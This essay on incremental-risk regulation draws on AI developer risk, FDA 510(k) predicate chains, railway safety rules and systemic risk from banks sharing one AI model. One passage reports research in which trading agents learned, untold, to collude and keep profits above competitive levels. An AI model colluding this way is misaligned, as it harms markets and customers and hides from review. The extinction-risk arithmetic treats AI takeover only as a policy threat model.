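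This failure is different from accumulation. A cap that applied to every release from the beginning would have stopped whichever model came first, since that model added 26 deaths to a world without the other. A cap introduced after the models are released fails because each model the regulator examines seems harmless to keep. Frontier AI is in roughly this position, since many capable models were on sale before most of the laws about them took effect.

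### Krueger's objections

David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and founder of the nonprofit Evitable, described marginal risk as baby steps towards catastrophe in a newsletter post. He objects more to adopting marginal risk as a policy standard than to any particular person's reasons for building AI.

One objection is that developers can evade a cap by splitting a large increase into smaller steps without slowing down. A model that adds 20 deaths would break the limit of five, but four versions that add five each would comply, even if the fourth came out on the date planned for the original model. Krueger notes that a regulator could limit how fast a developer adds risk, but had not seen anyone propose this. A yearly allowance for each company would address the case of the four versions.

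A limit on each company's added risk would not account for the number of companies. Krueger points out that if ten developers each raise the risk by 1% a month, the total rises by 10% a month. With compounding, the monthly rise is slightly higher, and after a year the risk is 3.3 times as high. A new company could also get its own allowance, so the overall limit would loosen whenever one entered the industry.

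Krueger's moral objection is that other people's recklessness is no excuse. If a laboratory working on dangerous viruses had such poor security that it had a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, discovering that a second laboratory was just as careless would not make this acceptable. Hardly anyone would disagree, but the example doesn't quite show a flaw in regulating incremental risk, because the increment is large. Over a year, one such laboratory has an 11.4% chance of starting a pandemic and two independent ones have a 21.4% chance, so the second adds ten percentage points. A regulator who used incremental risk correctly would close it without needing the moral objection. The harder case is one in which the increment really is tiny.

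Krueger at first thought that such cases would be rare among AI developers. There are three to ten frontier developers, depending on how one counts, so Krueger estimated in the post that one developer's marginal risk should be between a tenth and a third of the total. Even a tenth of a serious risk of human extinction would be unacceptable.

A commenter replied with a counterexample in which each developer independently has an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI that could kill everyone, and a 10% chance of having aligned it well enough by then that it won't. The first developer to build one decides the outcome, because an aligned system would prevent later misaligned ones. With n developers, the chance of extinction is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ).

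| Developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance of extinction | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds about a thirty-first of the total risk, rather than a third, and a fourth would add less than 0.6 percentage points. If a government introduced a cap of one percentage point per developer at that stage, the fourth could enter even though humanity faced an 89% chance of extinction. Closing any one of the first three developers would lower that risk by less than three points, although closing all three would eliminate it. The same cap would have worked if it had been in force before anyone started, because it would have blocked the first developer, which added 72 points.

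The numbers are deliberately extreme, and the commenter acknowledged that the calculation leaves out two things: the developers might agree to hold back together, and each additional developer makes it more likely that one would break such an agreement.

Krueger accepted the correction and correctly replied that dividing the total among the developers is more accurate when the risk is smaller. For example, if three developers each have an independent 1% chance of disaster, the total is 2.97% and each adds 0.98 points, almost exactly a third. A footnote to the post now says that its estimate is too high for two reasons. Disasters can be overdetermined, meaning they would have happened even without a given developer, and the developers' chances are correlated because they use similar technology. The footnote adds that more developers means more competition, which could encourage each of them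 to take greater risks.

These concessions weaken the claim that every developer's increment must be large, but they support the accumulation objection because they show how every developer can truthfully report a small increment while the total is enormous.

### Can an act that changes nothing be wrong?

If withdrawing model A would save nobody, it is hard to say what its developer does wrong by selling it. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued that an act can be wrong because of what a group of people do together. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, explains the second of the five mistakes as judging an act only by what it changes on its own. Parfit's example was two men who shoot someone at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed. Neither man makes the victim's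 fate worse, but together they commit a murder.

Four years later Parfit withdrew the argument. "I now believe that the mistake was mine," he wrote in *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft which argues that the effects of single acts are enough. The draft relies on a distinction between what people ought to do if they knew all the facts and what they ought to do given what they have reason to believe. Blame depends on the second. If neither gunman knew about the other, each had every reason to expect that his shot would kill, so each acted wrongly. If they had agreed on the plan beforehand, each did wrong by agreeing, because that made the other's shot more likely.

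The remaining case is a person who is certain that others will cause the harm anyway and who did nothing to encourage them. On Parfit's revised view, the effects of this person's act do not make it wrong, though the motive may still deserve blame. The book chapter *Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects Parfit's original position but gives motives a larger role. It argues that in such cases intentions determine whether an act is wrong or permissible, and that they affect who is liable to pay compensation or face punishment.

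Few AI developers can be so certain about their rivals. Suppose there is a 20% chance that if A's developer held back, B's would do the same. Holding back would then prevent 0.2 × 26 = 5.2 expected deaths a year, although A's incremental risk, measured with B on the market, is zero. If holding back had no downside, Parfit would call it the dominant choice, since it can't make the outcome worse and may make it better. If A would also save three lives a year in medicine, holding back would still be right at 20%, but not at 10%, when it would prevent only 2.6 expected deaths a year.

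Parfit separates this from a case in which everyone would do better by acting together, but one person acting alone makes things worse. Anthropic describes its own position this way when it argues that a lone pause would raise the total risk. Much of the disagreement between Krueger and the developers is therefore about two factual questions, how likely restraint is to spread and how much damage it does if it doesn't.

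The puzzle is much less serious for a legislature. In Parfit's reasoning, each developer takes the other's conduct as given when deciding what to do, but a legislature can change the conduct of both without first settling whether either is to blame.

Parfit never gave up the simpler point that a tiny effect on each of a great many people can be a large harm in total. This applies when each release adds a little harm of its own. In his Harmless Torturers case, each of many torturers presses a button that increases the pain of many victims by an amount too small to notice, and together they cause agony. Parfit held that each torturer therefore acts wrongly, and suggested imagining the same total harm concentrated on one person.

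A regulator can make the opposite error by looking only at the risk to each individual. If a release raises 200 million people's annual chance of death by one in 100 million, no one will notice or have much reason to worry, but two more people are expected to die each year. By Parfit's reasoning, this is as bad as a release that kills two people whose names are known.

Parfit also rejected the "share-of-the-total" view, which holds each person responsible for an equal share of the total (discussed in Chappell 2021, *Parfit's Ethics*). Equal shares give the right answer only if every additional act does as much harm as the average one. In the example with three AI developers, an equal share would be nearly 30 points, ten times what any one developer could prevent by leaving. A developer deciding whether to leave should use the smaller figure, along with any effect its departure would have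 on the others.

### Medical devices cleared by comparison

American regulation of medical devices is a well-documented case of approving products one small step at a time. Until 1976, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally did not review medical devices before they were sold. The Medical Device Amendments of that year sorted devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class III devices, the riskiest, were supposed to prove that their products were safe and effective, a process called premarket approval. For most other devices that needed any review, Congress created a less demanding process, called 510(k) after a section of the law.

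A manufacturer using this route notifies the FDA at least 90 days before selling a device and argues that it is "substantially equivalent" to one that is already legal to sell, called the predicate. The FDA must find that the two have the same intended use and either that they have the same technological characteristics, or that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

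A predicate may itself have entered the market through 510(k). *Harmonizing Safety and Speed* (2024), a study of the clearance process, lists two other kinds of predicate: devices on sale before May 28, 1976, which did not need clinical tests, and devices the FDA has moved down from Class III. Applicants may also cite several predicates. A device cleared in 2020 might therefore resemble one from 2012, which resembled one from 2001, and so on back to a product that nobody tested in a clinical trial.

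In the terms used for AI, the legal standard caps incremental risk at zero, since a new device may not be less safe than its predicate. Risk would never rise along a chain of devices if reviewers could detect every difference, but in practice they miss small ones. Suppose each device in a chain of fifteen is 10% more likely to fail than the one before, and the tests are too crude to show it. The last device will fail almost four times as often as the first (1.1¹⁴ is about 3.8), even though reviewers found each new device no less safe than its predicate. Critics of the route call this gradual change "predicate creep" or "predicate drift".

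At the FDA's request, an Institute of Medicine committee reviewed the 510(k) route in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). It reported that about a third of devices reached the market through 510(k), 1% through premarket approval, and 67% with no prior review because they were exempt. The committee concluded that 510(k) was mostly not designed to evaluate safety and effectiveness, and could not be made to do so while its standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device.

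When the FDA classified the devices of 1976, which began the chain of predicates, its expert panels considered the risks of each type of device, but neither they nor the agency assessed the clinical safety of individual products. Clearance means only that a device is as safe as its predicate, which is little assurance to a patient if nobody established how safe the predicate was. The committee also found that nearly all devices with new technological characteristics were still judged equivalent.

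The committee recommended replacing 510(k), as soon as reasonably possible, with a system that would give reasonable assurance of safety throughout a device's life. But it did not believe that unsafe devices had caused a public-health crisis, and it thought that long clinical use gave at least some confidence in the older ones. It also had too little information to say whether 510(k) had helped or hindered innovation. The committee had therefore shown that the process could not guarantee safety, but not that devices had become less safe.

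### The ancestry of a hip implant

Researchers traced the whole chain for one device, the ASR XL, a hip implant made by DePuy in which a metal ball moves in a metal socket. The FDA cleared it in 2008. The agency classified such implants as high-risk but had not yet finished moving these older device types to premarket approval, so the ASR XL reached patients without a clinical trial.

Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the implant's predicates, their predicates and so on in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), and found 95 different devices. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported in *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) that the claim of equivalence ultimately rested on three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Surgeons had stopped using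 all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips.

The ASR XL had much the same problem. The Australian joint registry showed a high rate of repeat surgery after nine months, and the rate then became much worse. DePuy eventually recalled the implant. Metal-on-metal hips in general often had repeat surgery rates at least four times those of traditional implants, according to UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013). The metal can also release chromium into the blood.

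The hips at the start of the chain were already bad, so this history is not a clean example of small increases adding up. The law also contributed, because it disqualified a predicate only if the FDA had removed it from the market or a court had found it misbranded or adulterated. A product that its maker had stopped selling or voluntarily recalled was still eligible. In 2012 Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, said that the agency was legally required to accept such predicates.

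The ASR XL also combined features from different earlier devices. Its surface, metal-on-metal joint and ball size each had a precedent (although the balls were larger than before), but no earlier device had all three. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate". Like the AI model and the laboratory tool, the features add little risk separately and much more together. A reviewer who checks one feature at a time will miss this.

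Later evidence at least partly fits this explanation. The FDA received analyses of over 2,000 failed metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had removed. FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* reports that these hips had worn more than the tests submitted for clearance predicted, and that larger balls were among the features that may be linked to greater wear. The removed hips may not represent all patients, so this doesn't prove that size was the cause. Since May 2016, manufacturers have needed premarket approval to sell metal-on-metal total hips, and no approved ones are on the US market.

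### Do bad predicates lead to bad devices?

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), one of two studies published together that January, examined 156 devices that had entered the market through 510(k) and were subject to a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious type of recall, for products with a high probability of causing serious harm or death. Of the 127 devices whose predicates could be identified, 56 (44%) had used a predicate with its own Class I recall.

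They then looked at new devices that had cited recalled ones as predicates. These were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a Class I recall, with a 95% interval from 3.59 to 11.4. Part of this difference may come from the type of product, because a device that keeps a patient alive is more likely to have a serious recall than a simpler one, and so are its predicates. Matching reduces this problem but may not remove it.

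*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) covers a much larger sample of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 11.4% of them had been subject to a Class I recall or a less serious Class II recall. Devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than those whose predicates had none, with an interval from 2.8 to 15.8.

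However, only 0.8% of the sample, or about 280 devices, had predicates with three or more ongoing recalls. Even if those predicates caused the entire difference, they would explain about 26 of the 4,007 recalled devices. Almost 94% of applicants cited no predicate with an ongoing recall. Banning the worst predicates would therefore be sensible and affect few applicants, but it would not prevent most recalls.

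The same data offer some support for the concern about split predicates. Applicants cited 2.6 predicates on average, and an increase of one standard deviation in that number was associated with a 1.25 percentage point higher chance of a recall. Complicated devices probably need more predicates and also have more ways to fail, so a higher number may indicate risk rather than cause it. Neither study measured whether devices become more dangerous with each step in a chain, as the accumulation objection predicts. Recalls also depend on how closely manufacturers and the FDA watch a product.

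### The FDA's reforms

The FDA has mostly tried to improve the choice of predicates. JD Supra, a legal publisher, reports that starting in 2012 the agency moved 1,477 lower-class devices into Class III so that applicants could no longer cite them. A fifth of clearances rested on a predicate more than ten years old, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2018), and in late 2018 the FDA considered publishing a list of the devices involved to encourage manufacturers to use newer predicates.

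A predicate's age turned out to be a poor guide. Everhart and colleagues found slightly fewer recalls among devices whose newest predicate was relatively old. After public comments, the FDA acknowledged that an older implant may have years of safety data, while a recent software predicate is more likely to have modern protection against cyberattacks. The FDA's draft *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (September 2023) instead recommends predicates that were tested with well-established methods, perform at least as well as expected, and have no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

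These are good criteria, and the last would have excluded a hip its maker had recalled for a faulty design. But the draft is not binding and does not change the legal standard. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still lists the draft as "Under Construction", a category for documents the agency will develop as resources permit, behind two lists of documents it planned to publish that year.

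A more fundamental change came in 2019, when the FDA opened a route that relies less on predicates. In *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D. and Jeff Shuren, M.D*, Gottlieb and Shuren (2019) announced that makers of certain well-understood devices could show that they met fixed performance criteria instead of running comparative tests against an older product. If the criteria are sound, errors can't build up from one device to the next, because the twentieth device must pass the same test as the first. The method is limited to familiar products, however, because the FDA has to know enough about a type of device to write the criteria. Gottlieb and Shuren defended 510(k) as a whole and said that countless patients had benefited from it.

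Stricter review also has limits. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that of the high-risk treatment devices the FDA approved over about a decade, more than a third later had serious recalls. That share is higher than the 11.4% for 510(k) devices, but these devices are more dangerous to begin with and the two studies counted different recalls, so the comparison is weak evidence of which process is better. The researchers found no consistent features that would have identified the problem devices in advance, and recommended closer monitoring after sale.

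### At least as safe as the best

GAMAB requires a new railway or other transport system in Europe to be at least as safe overall as existing ones, so engineers may accept more of one risk if they reduce another by as much. Like the 510(k) standard, it permits no overall increase in risk, but it leaves less freedom to choose a weak comparison. An American manufacturer may compare a new device with any eligible predicate, while the stricter form of GAMAB requires a new system to match the state of the art.

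Suppose reviewers in both fields overlook any increase in risk of up to 5%. After twenty steps along a chain of predicates, the last device could be 2.65 times as dangerous as the original. Each new railway system is compared with the safest one so far, so even the twentieth could be at most 5% more dangerous than that one, and any safer system raises the standard for those built after it.

Under the EU's 2013 regulation on railway risk assessment, a company may justify a change by comparing it with a reference system only if that system has proved acceptably safe in use and still qualifies for approval today. This rule would have stopped the hip implant, because the three hips from before 1976 would have met neither condition.

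GAMAB limits the risk of each system, though, not the number of systems. If a country runs twice as many trains at the same level of safety, it should expect about twice as many deaths. That is usually acceptable, partly because many of the passengers would otherwise travel by car, which is more dangerous.

The rule also needs a record of how safe the existing systems are. Railway engineers have decades of accident statistics, but the best frontier model may have been on sale for only a few months. A developer that compares each new model only with its own previous one is creating a chain of comparisons much like the FDA's. If a new model poses a danger that no earlier system did, there is nothing to compare it with.

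## Harms that no single system causes

A rule like GAMAB can keep each new system at least as safe as the best existing one, but it can't prevent harms that depend on how many people use the same system or on how systems affect one another. These harms can grow while every product becomes safer, even if regulators measure each increment correctly.

### Twenty banks and one model

Suppose a country has twenty banks, each with its own payment software. Every year, each bank has a 2% chance of a fault that stops its payments for a day and costs $10 million. A vendor offers an AI model that does the same work with a 1% chance of such a fault. Each bank reviews the model, correctly finds that switching would halve its expected loss from $200,000 a year to $100,000, and switches.

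The old faults were independent, so when one bank stopped, the other nineteen were almost certainly working. A fault in the shared model stops every bank that uses it on the same day. Suppose the country can cope with up to eleven banks stopping at once, but if twelve or more stop, shops can't take payments, employers can't pay wages, and the disruption causes a further $3 billion in damage. The expected loss per year is then:

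- with separate software, 20 × 2% × $10 million = $4 million
- with the shared model, 1% × (20 × $10 million + $3 billion) = $32 million.

The total is eight times as high, although every bank has halved its own risk. The table shows what happens as the banks switch one after another.

| Bank that switches | Change in its own expected loss | Change in the country's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the first eleven | −$0.1 million | −$0.1 million |
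| The twelfth | −$0.1 million | +$29.9 million |
| Each of the last eight | −$0.1 million | −$0.1 million |

A regulator who calculated the effect on the whole country would stop the twelfth bank, even though it was no less careful than the eleventh. Once all twenty have switched, a regulator who correctly assessed any one bank alone would leave things as they are, because going back to its old software would raise that bank's expected loss by $100,000 and the other nineteen could still cause the crisis. Nine banks would have to go back together, which would add $900,000 a year to their own losses and remove $30 million of expected damage. It would be better still if ten banks used this model and ten used an equally reliable one with unrelated faults, since the expected loss would then be only $2 million.

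Something similar has happened with ordinary software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day.

Lenders that share a model can also repeat the same wrong decision. If five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants, and their errors are independent, all five will refuse one good applicant in 100,000. If they all use the same model with the same data, all five will refuse one in ten. Arbel, Tokson and Lin make a related point about discrimination in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They accept that people are biased too, but expect the biases of algorithms to interact and compound across many parts of society in a way that the biases of uncoordinated individuals do not.

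### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

In finance, systemic risk usually means the risk that trouble in one place will spread until the whole system stops working properly. Banks lend to one another, so one failure can cause others. Losses can also spread between firms that have no dealings with each other. In August 2007, one or more large funds that traded shares by mathematical rules had to sell quickly. Their sales moved prices against other funds with similar holdings, which lost money too (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026, *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*).

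Aldridge and Krawciw expect the same from AI trading systems that learn from the same public data. In their simulation of two trading agents, crowding raised the risk of both suffering a large loss at once from 39.2% to 79.3%. The data are synthetic, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but do not estimate the risk in real markets. Aldridge and Krawciw also cite research in which trading agents learned to keep profits above the competitive level without communicating or being told to collude, so reviewing one agent's instructions would reveal nothing wrong.

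Legal scholars often use "systemic risk" to mean damage to the institutions and habits a society depends on. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) describes it as the "gradual erosion of social and political institutions and values". For example, an algorithm that recommends videos may push many users slightly towards extremes if it can get more clicks by making their tastes more predictable, and people with extreme views are more predictable. Arbel and colleagues give the example of fraud with cloned voices and faces. Each fraud has a victim, but if people stop trusting any call or video, everyone is worse off, including people nobody has tried to cheat.

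The EU AI Act uses "systemic" in a third, narrower sense. Under *Article 51* and the definition it relies on, a risk is systemic only if it is "specific to" the high-impact capabilities of some general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on a model.

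The twenty banks face a systemic risk in the financial sense. If a serious failure made people lose confidence in electronic payments, the banks might also face one in the legal scholars' sense. It is much less clear that they face one under the AI Act.

### What the EU definition leaves out

If the banks' model can only process payments, it is not a general-purpose model, and the Act's rules on systemic risk do not apply to it. If it is a general-purpose model well behind the frontier, it probably lacks high-impact capabilities, although the European Commission can still designate it as a systemic risk if its impact is equivalent to that of a model with those capabilities. Even if it is a frontier model, the vendor could argue that the danger is not "specific to" advanced capabilities, since a very simple program would cause the same crisis if twelve banks depended on it.

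The preamble supports a broader reading. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists disruptions of critical sectors among the systemic risks, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city or field of activity. But the next recital, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* page, attributes systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities". A preamble can help a court interpret an EU law but can't override its articles, so the vendor would have a reasonable case.

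The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists four risks that every developer who follows it must assess:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

None of them covers an accidental fault in a model that everyone uses. They also leave out unemployment and the slow loss of skills when people hand their work to AI. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that early drafts also included violations of fundamental rights on the core list. The third draft moved these to a secondary category because the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee every use.

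Developers must also look for other risks. The Code's appendices mention critical infrastructure, economic security and concentration of power, and their possible sources of risk include the number of a model's business users and its interactions with other AI systems. A conscientious developer could therefore find the danger to the twenty banks, but it would have to know which banks use its model and whether they have working backups. It is also supposed to assess only the risks that stem from its own model. If ten banks used one model and ten used another, and both models ran in the same data centre, neither developer could easily notice that a single power failure could stop all twenty.

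### Why developers neglect these harms

Kolt calls rare, hard-to-predict disasters from AI "algorithmic black swans", after the trader and writer Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that people can explain only in hindsight. Kolt argues that the market will not prevent these disasters because competition discourages AI laboratories from spending on safety, and because the laboratories pay for only a fraction of the harm they may cause.

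Kolt's main example is an AI tool that writes computer code with security flaws. The flaws do some harm to the programmers who use the tool, but they do the most harm to the people who later use the programmers' software. These people have no contract with the tool's developer and may be unable to trace the flaw to the tool. Each may lose too little to justify a lawsuit, and the total damage may be more than any company or insurer could pay. Kolt compares this to carbon emissions, which also mostly harm people other than the producer.

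The argument fits the bank case well. The vendor earns as much from the twelfth bank as from the eleventh, and the $3 billion in damage falls largely on shops and workers who aren't its customers. Making the vendor liable for the full amount would give it a reason to refuse the twelfth bank, but only if it could pay. If the vendor is worth $200 million, its owners would lose the same amount in a $3 billion crisis as in a $200 million one.

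Kolt recommends that governments use several regulatory methods that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, and give more weight to worst cases when comparing costs and benefits. Kolt's criticism of the EU AI Act is partly out of date, because it addressed a draft that let developers avoid most duties by excluding high-risk uses in their instructions. The final Act has separate duties for general-purpose models. But Kolt's more basic objection still applies to much of the law. The Act grew out of product safety rules, which are designed to protect individual consumers and work less well against harm to institutions.

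### Regulating AI as a technology

Arbel and colleagues want governments to regulate AI itself as well as its applications, and they call this "systemic regulation". They were responding partly to an IBM representative who had told Congress to regulate only the applications. They give four reasons:

1. Some risks are inherent in the technology. A system that predicts from historical data, for example, tends to carry past discrimination forward.
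2. A separate law for each risk would be slow and expensive and would leave gaps.
3. People use general-purpose systems in ways their developers never intended, and nobody can easily contain a system after release.
4. New harms will appear that no law about a particular use anticipated.

They propose that an agency review systems from design and training through to deployment, possibly with a licence for each new system and each new context of use. They cite an experiment at OpenAI to show how early things can go wrong. A programming error reversed the sign of the training objective, so the model learned to produce the text that people had rated worst. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. A rule about applications would not have covered this, because no application existed yet.

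The third and fourth reasons are the strongest, particularly for open-weight models. But a licence for the technology would not by itself protect the twenty banks. An agency that tested the payment model would find that it halves the rate of faults and would be right to approve it. The twelfth bank would not need another licence, since eleven banks would already be using the model in the same context. To prevent the crisis, the agency would have to count users and put conditions on the licence, such as a cap on the share of the country's payments that the model handles. Arbel and colleagues' scheme could include such conditions, but they are needed because the banks all depend on the same software, and they would be needed just as much if that software contained no AI.

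### What risk assessments tend to miss

In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, examines the limits of risk regulation. She observes that American and European lawmakers have both turned to it, with impact assessments as the main tool. A shorter version, Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, accepts that risk regulation seems a good fit in many ways, because AI harms tend to be widespread and hard for a court to trace to a cause. But it also brings problems already known from other fields.

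Risk regulation usually tries to fix a technology so that people can use it, and seldom addresses whether they should use it at all. Each of the twenty banks asked whether the model was reliable enough, but none asked whether so many banks should rely on one model, and nobody had given them that job.

Risk regulation also favours harms that are easy to count. An analyst can put a price on a day without payments, but not on privacy or dignity, and may therefore leave these out. Experts may also make political choices that look technical. In the bank case, someone has to decide how long a breakdown the country should tolerate and how much to spend on avoiding it, which can't be settled by estimating probabilities. Even if every bank completes its review before release, the reviews don't compensate people harmed afterwards, such as a worker who misses a rent payment because of the fault.

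Finally, complex systems tend to produce many small failures and a few very large ones, so a good record is weak evidence of safety. The shared model has a 90% chance of running for ten years without a fault (0.99¹⁰). By then the banks might well have dismissed the people who knew how to run the old software.

Kaminski worries that risk regulation focuses on whole populations and overlooks individuals who differ from the average, while Kolt worries that product safety law focuses on individuals and overlooks society. Both can be right, though they seem to disagree. An assessment that adds up the average user's losses will leave out the harm to the person who gets five refusals and the harm to the payment system.

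### How supervisors judged banks before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors made the mistake in the twenty-bank example on a large scale by judging each bank mostly on its own. International rules from 1988 required a bank to have capital (money from shareholders and similar sources that can absorb losses) equal to at least 8% of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The requirement for a given loan was the same whether one bank or every bank had made loans like it.

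A rule that requires each bank to hold capital equal to at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets can make a crisis worse. Suppose a bank has $8 billion in capital and $100 billion in assets, all weighted at 100%. If it loses $2 billion, it has $6 billion in capital and $98 billion in assets. It can meet the rule again by selling $23 billion of assets and repaying debt, because $6 billion is 8% of the remaining $75 billion. This is prudent for one bank, but if many banks with similar assets do it in the same week, prices fall, every bank loses more, and they all have to sell again. Forced sales like these deepened the crisis of 2007 and 2008.

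### CoVaR

After the crisis, economists looked for ways to measure how much a bank contributes to losses across the whole system. One of the best known is CoVaR, which Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier set out in a paper of that name (2016). It builds on value at risk, a standard measure of how much a bank could lose. If a bank's 5% value at risk is $5 billion, there is a 5% chance it will lose more than $5 billion over the period measured.

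CoVaR is the value at risk of the whole financial system, given the condition of one bank. Adrian and Brunnermeier compare the figure when the bank is in distress with the figure when it is in its median, or typical, state:

A bank's ΔCoVaR is the financial system's value at risk when the bank is in distress minus the system's value at risk when the bank is in its typical state.

The table gives invented figures for two banks.

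| | Bank X | Bank Y |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's own value at risk | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| System's value at risk, bank in its typical state | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| System's value at risk, bank in distress | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| ΔCoVaR | $10 billion | $60 billion |

A supervisor who looked only at the first row would treat the banks alike, although distress at Y is associated with far greater danger to everyone else. Adrian and Brunnermeier found that an American financial institution's own value at risk was only loosely related to its ΔCoVaR. Firms that were larger, had more debt relative to their capital, or relied more on short-term borrowing to fund long-term assets tended to have a higher ΔCoVaR later. A forecast using data up to the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR that appeared during the crisis.

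A bank's distress and the system's losses may have the same cause, such as a fall in house prices, so ΔCoVaR does not show that the distress caused the losses. Adrian and Brunnermeier think it is useful that the measure captures such cases, because a small bank can be dangerous "as part of a herd" of banks that all do the same thing.

The twenty banks are in exactly this position. If the shared model stops one of them, it stops them all, and the country loses $3.2 billion, compared with nothing on a normal day. Each bank's ΔCoVaR for this fault is therefore $3.2 billion, so the measure would have revealed a danger that the banks' own reviews missed. However, ΔCoVaR attributes the whole loss to every bank, so the twenty figures add up to $64 billion, twenty times the actual loss. Incremental risk, measured after all the banks have switched, attributes none of the loss to any bank. A supervisor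 could use ΔCoVaR to identify the banks that need attention, but should not charge each of them for the full loss.

### Extra capital for the most important banks

Supervisors turned the idea of a bank's contribution into law with capital surcharges. In 2011 the Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, agreed that the world's most systemically important banks should hold extra capital. Supervisors score each bank on its size, its links with other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, its complexity and its activity across borders. The committee did not use CoVaR, partly because it doubted such models were reliable enough. The surcharge runs from 1% to 3.5% of risk-weighted assets. A bank with $1 trillion of such assets and a 2% surcharge must hold $20 billion more capital than the ordinary rules require.

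The US Federal Reserve explained its own version in terms of expected damage, which is the probability that a bank fails multiplied by the harm its failure would do to others. If one bank's failure would do four times as much harm as another's, the first bank should be a quarter as likely to fail. Extra capital can lower that probability.

The evidence on the surcharges is fairly encouraging. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, reviewed the post-crisis reforms for large banks in 2021. It found that these banks had become more resilient and that the benefits to society exceeded the costs. But regulators introduced the surcharges alongside stricter supervision and new rules for winding up failed banks, so the Board could not tell how much of the improvement came from each.

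The evidence on cost is better. Favara, Ivanov and Rezende (2021), in *GSIB Surcharges and Bank Lending*, found that American banks with higher surcharges lent less to companies, but that the companies largely made up the difference by borrowing from other banks. This suggests that the cost to the economy was limited, but it also means that some of the risk moved to banks with smaller surcharges or none. Other researchers found that some large banks shrank certain activities at the end of the year, when supervisors took the figures for the score, and expanded them again afterwards.

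Two bank failures in March 2023 show the limits of capital surcharges. Credit Suisse was subject to a surcharge and had more capital than the rules required, but its customers lost confidence and withdrew their money, and the Swiss government arranged a rescue by UBS. Silicon Valley Bank was too small for a surcharge, but American authorities judged that its collapse threatened the wider system and protected all its depositors. Its collapse was dangerous largely because many other banks had also lost money on long-term bonds as interest rates rose.

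### Charging for the contribution

The best reply to the objection is that a regulator can treat a contribution to systemic risk as an increment of its own, and the surcharges support this reply. The banks' reviews went wrong because they counted only each bank's own losses. Suppose the supervisor divides the $30 million of expected crisis damage equally among the banks that use the shared model. With twenty users, each pays $1.5 million a year. A bank that returns to its old software avoids the charge and loses only $100,000, so banks will drop the model until eleven users remain and the danger disappears. The supervisor doesn't need to ban the model or decide which banks may keep it.

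The charge works only if the supervisor knows which firms depend on which AI models. Banks have reported their loans and debts for decades, but there is no comparable record of the AI models they use. Aldridge and Krawciw found that of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI in regulatory filings, only 24 reported a formal policy for governing it. They also point out that a vendor can replace the model underlying a product without triggering an alert at the customer. Two banks that buy from different vendors may therefore depend on the same model without knowing it.

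Money is also a weaker remedy here than in banking, because capital can absorb losses but can't restart payments. The AI equivalent of a surcharge would be a duty to keep and regularly test a backup that does not depend on the same model. If nine of the twenty banks had a backup that worked within minutes, the crisis would not happen.

### Other laws and harmless uses

Some of these harms may not need AI law. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets financial supervisors designate a technology supplier as critical if many financial firms depend on it and could not easily replace it. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors can inspect such a supplier and recommend changes, and as a last resort national authorities can make financial firms stop using its services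 temporarily. A vendor whose model ran all twenty banks' payments would be an obvious candidate for designation, however simple or advanced the model was. These criteria fit the problem much better than the AI Act's definition does, but the law covers only finance, so it would not help if twenty hospitals shared a model.

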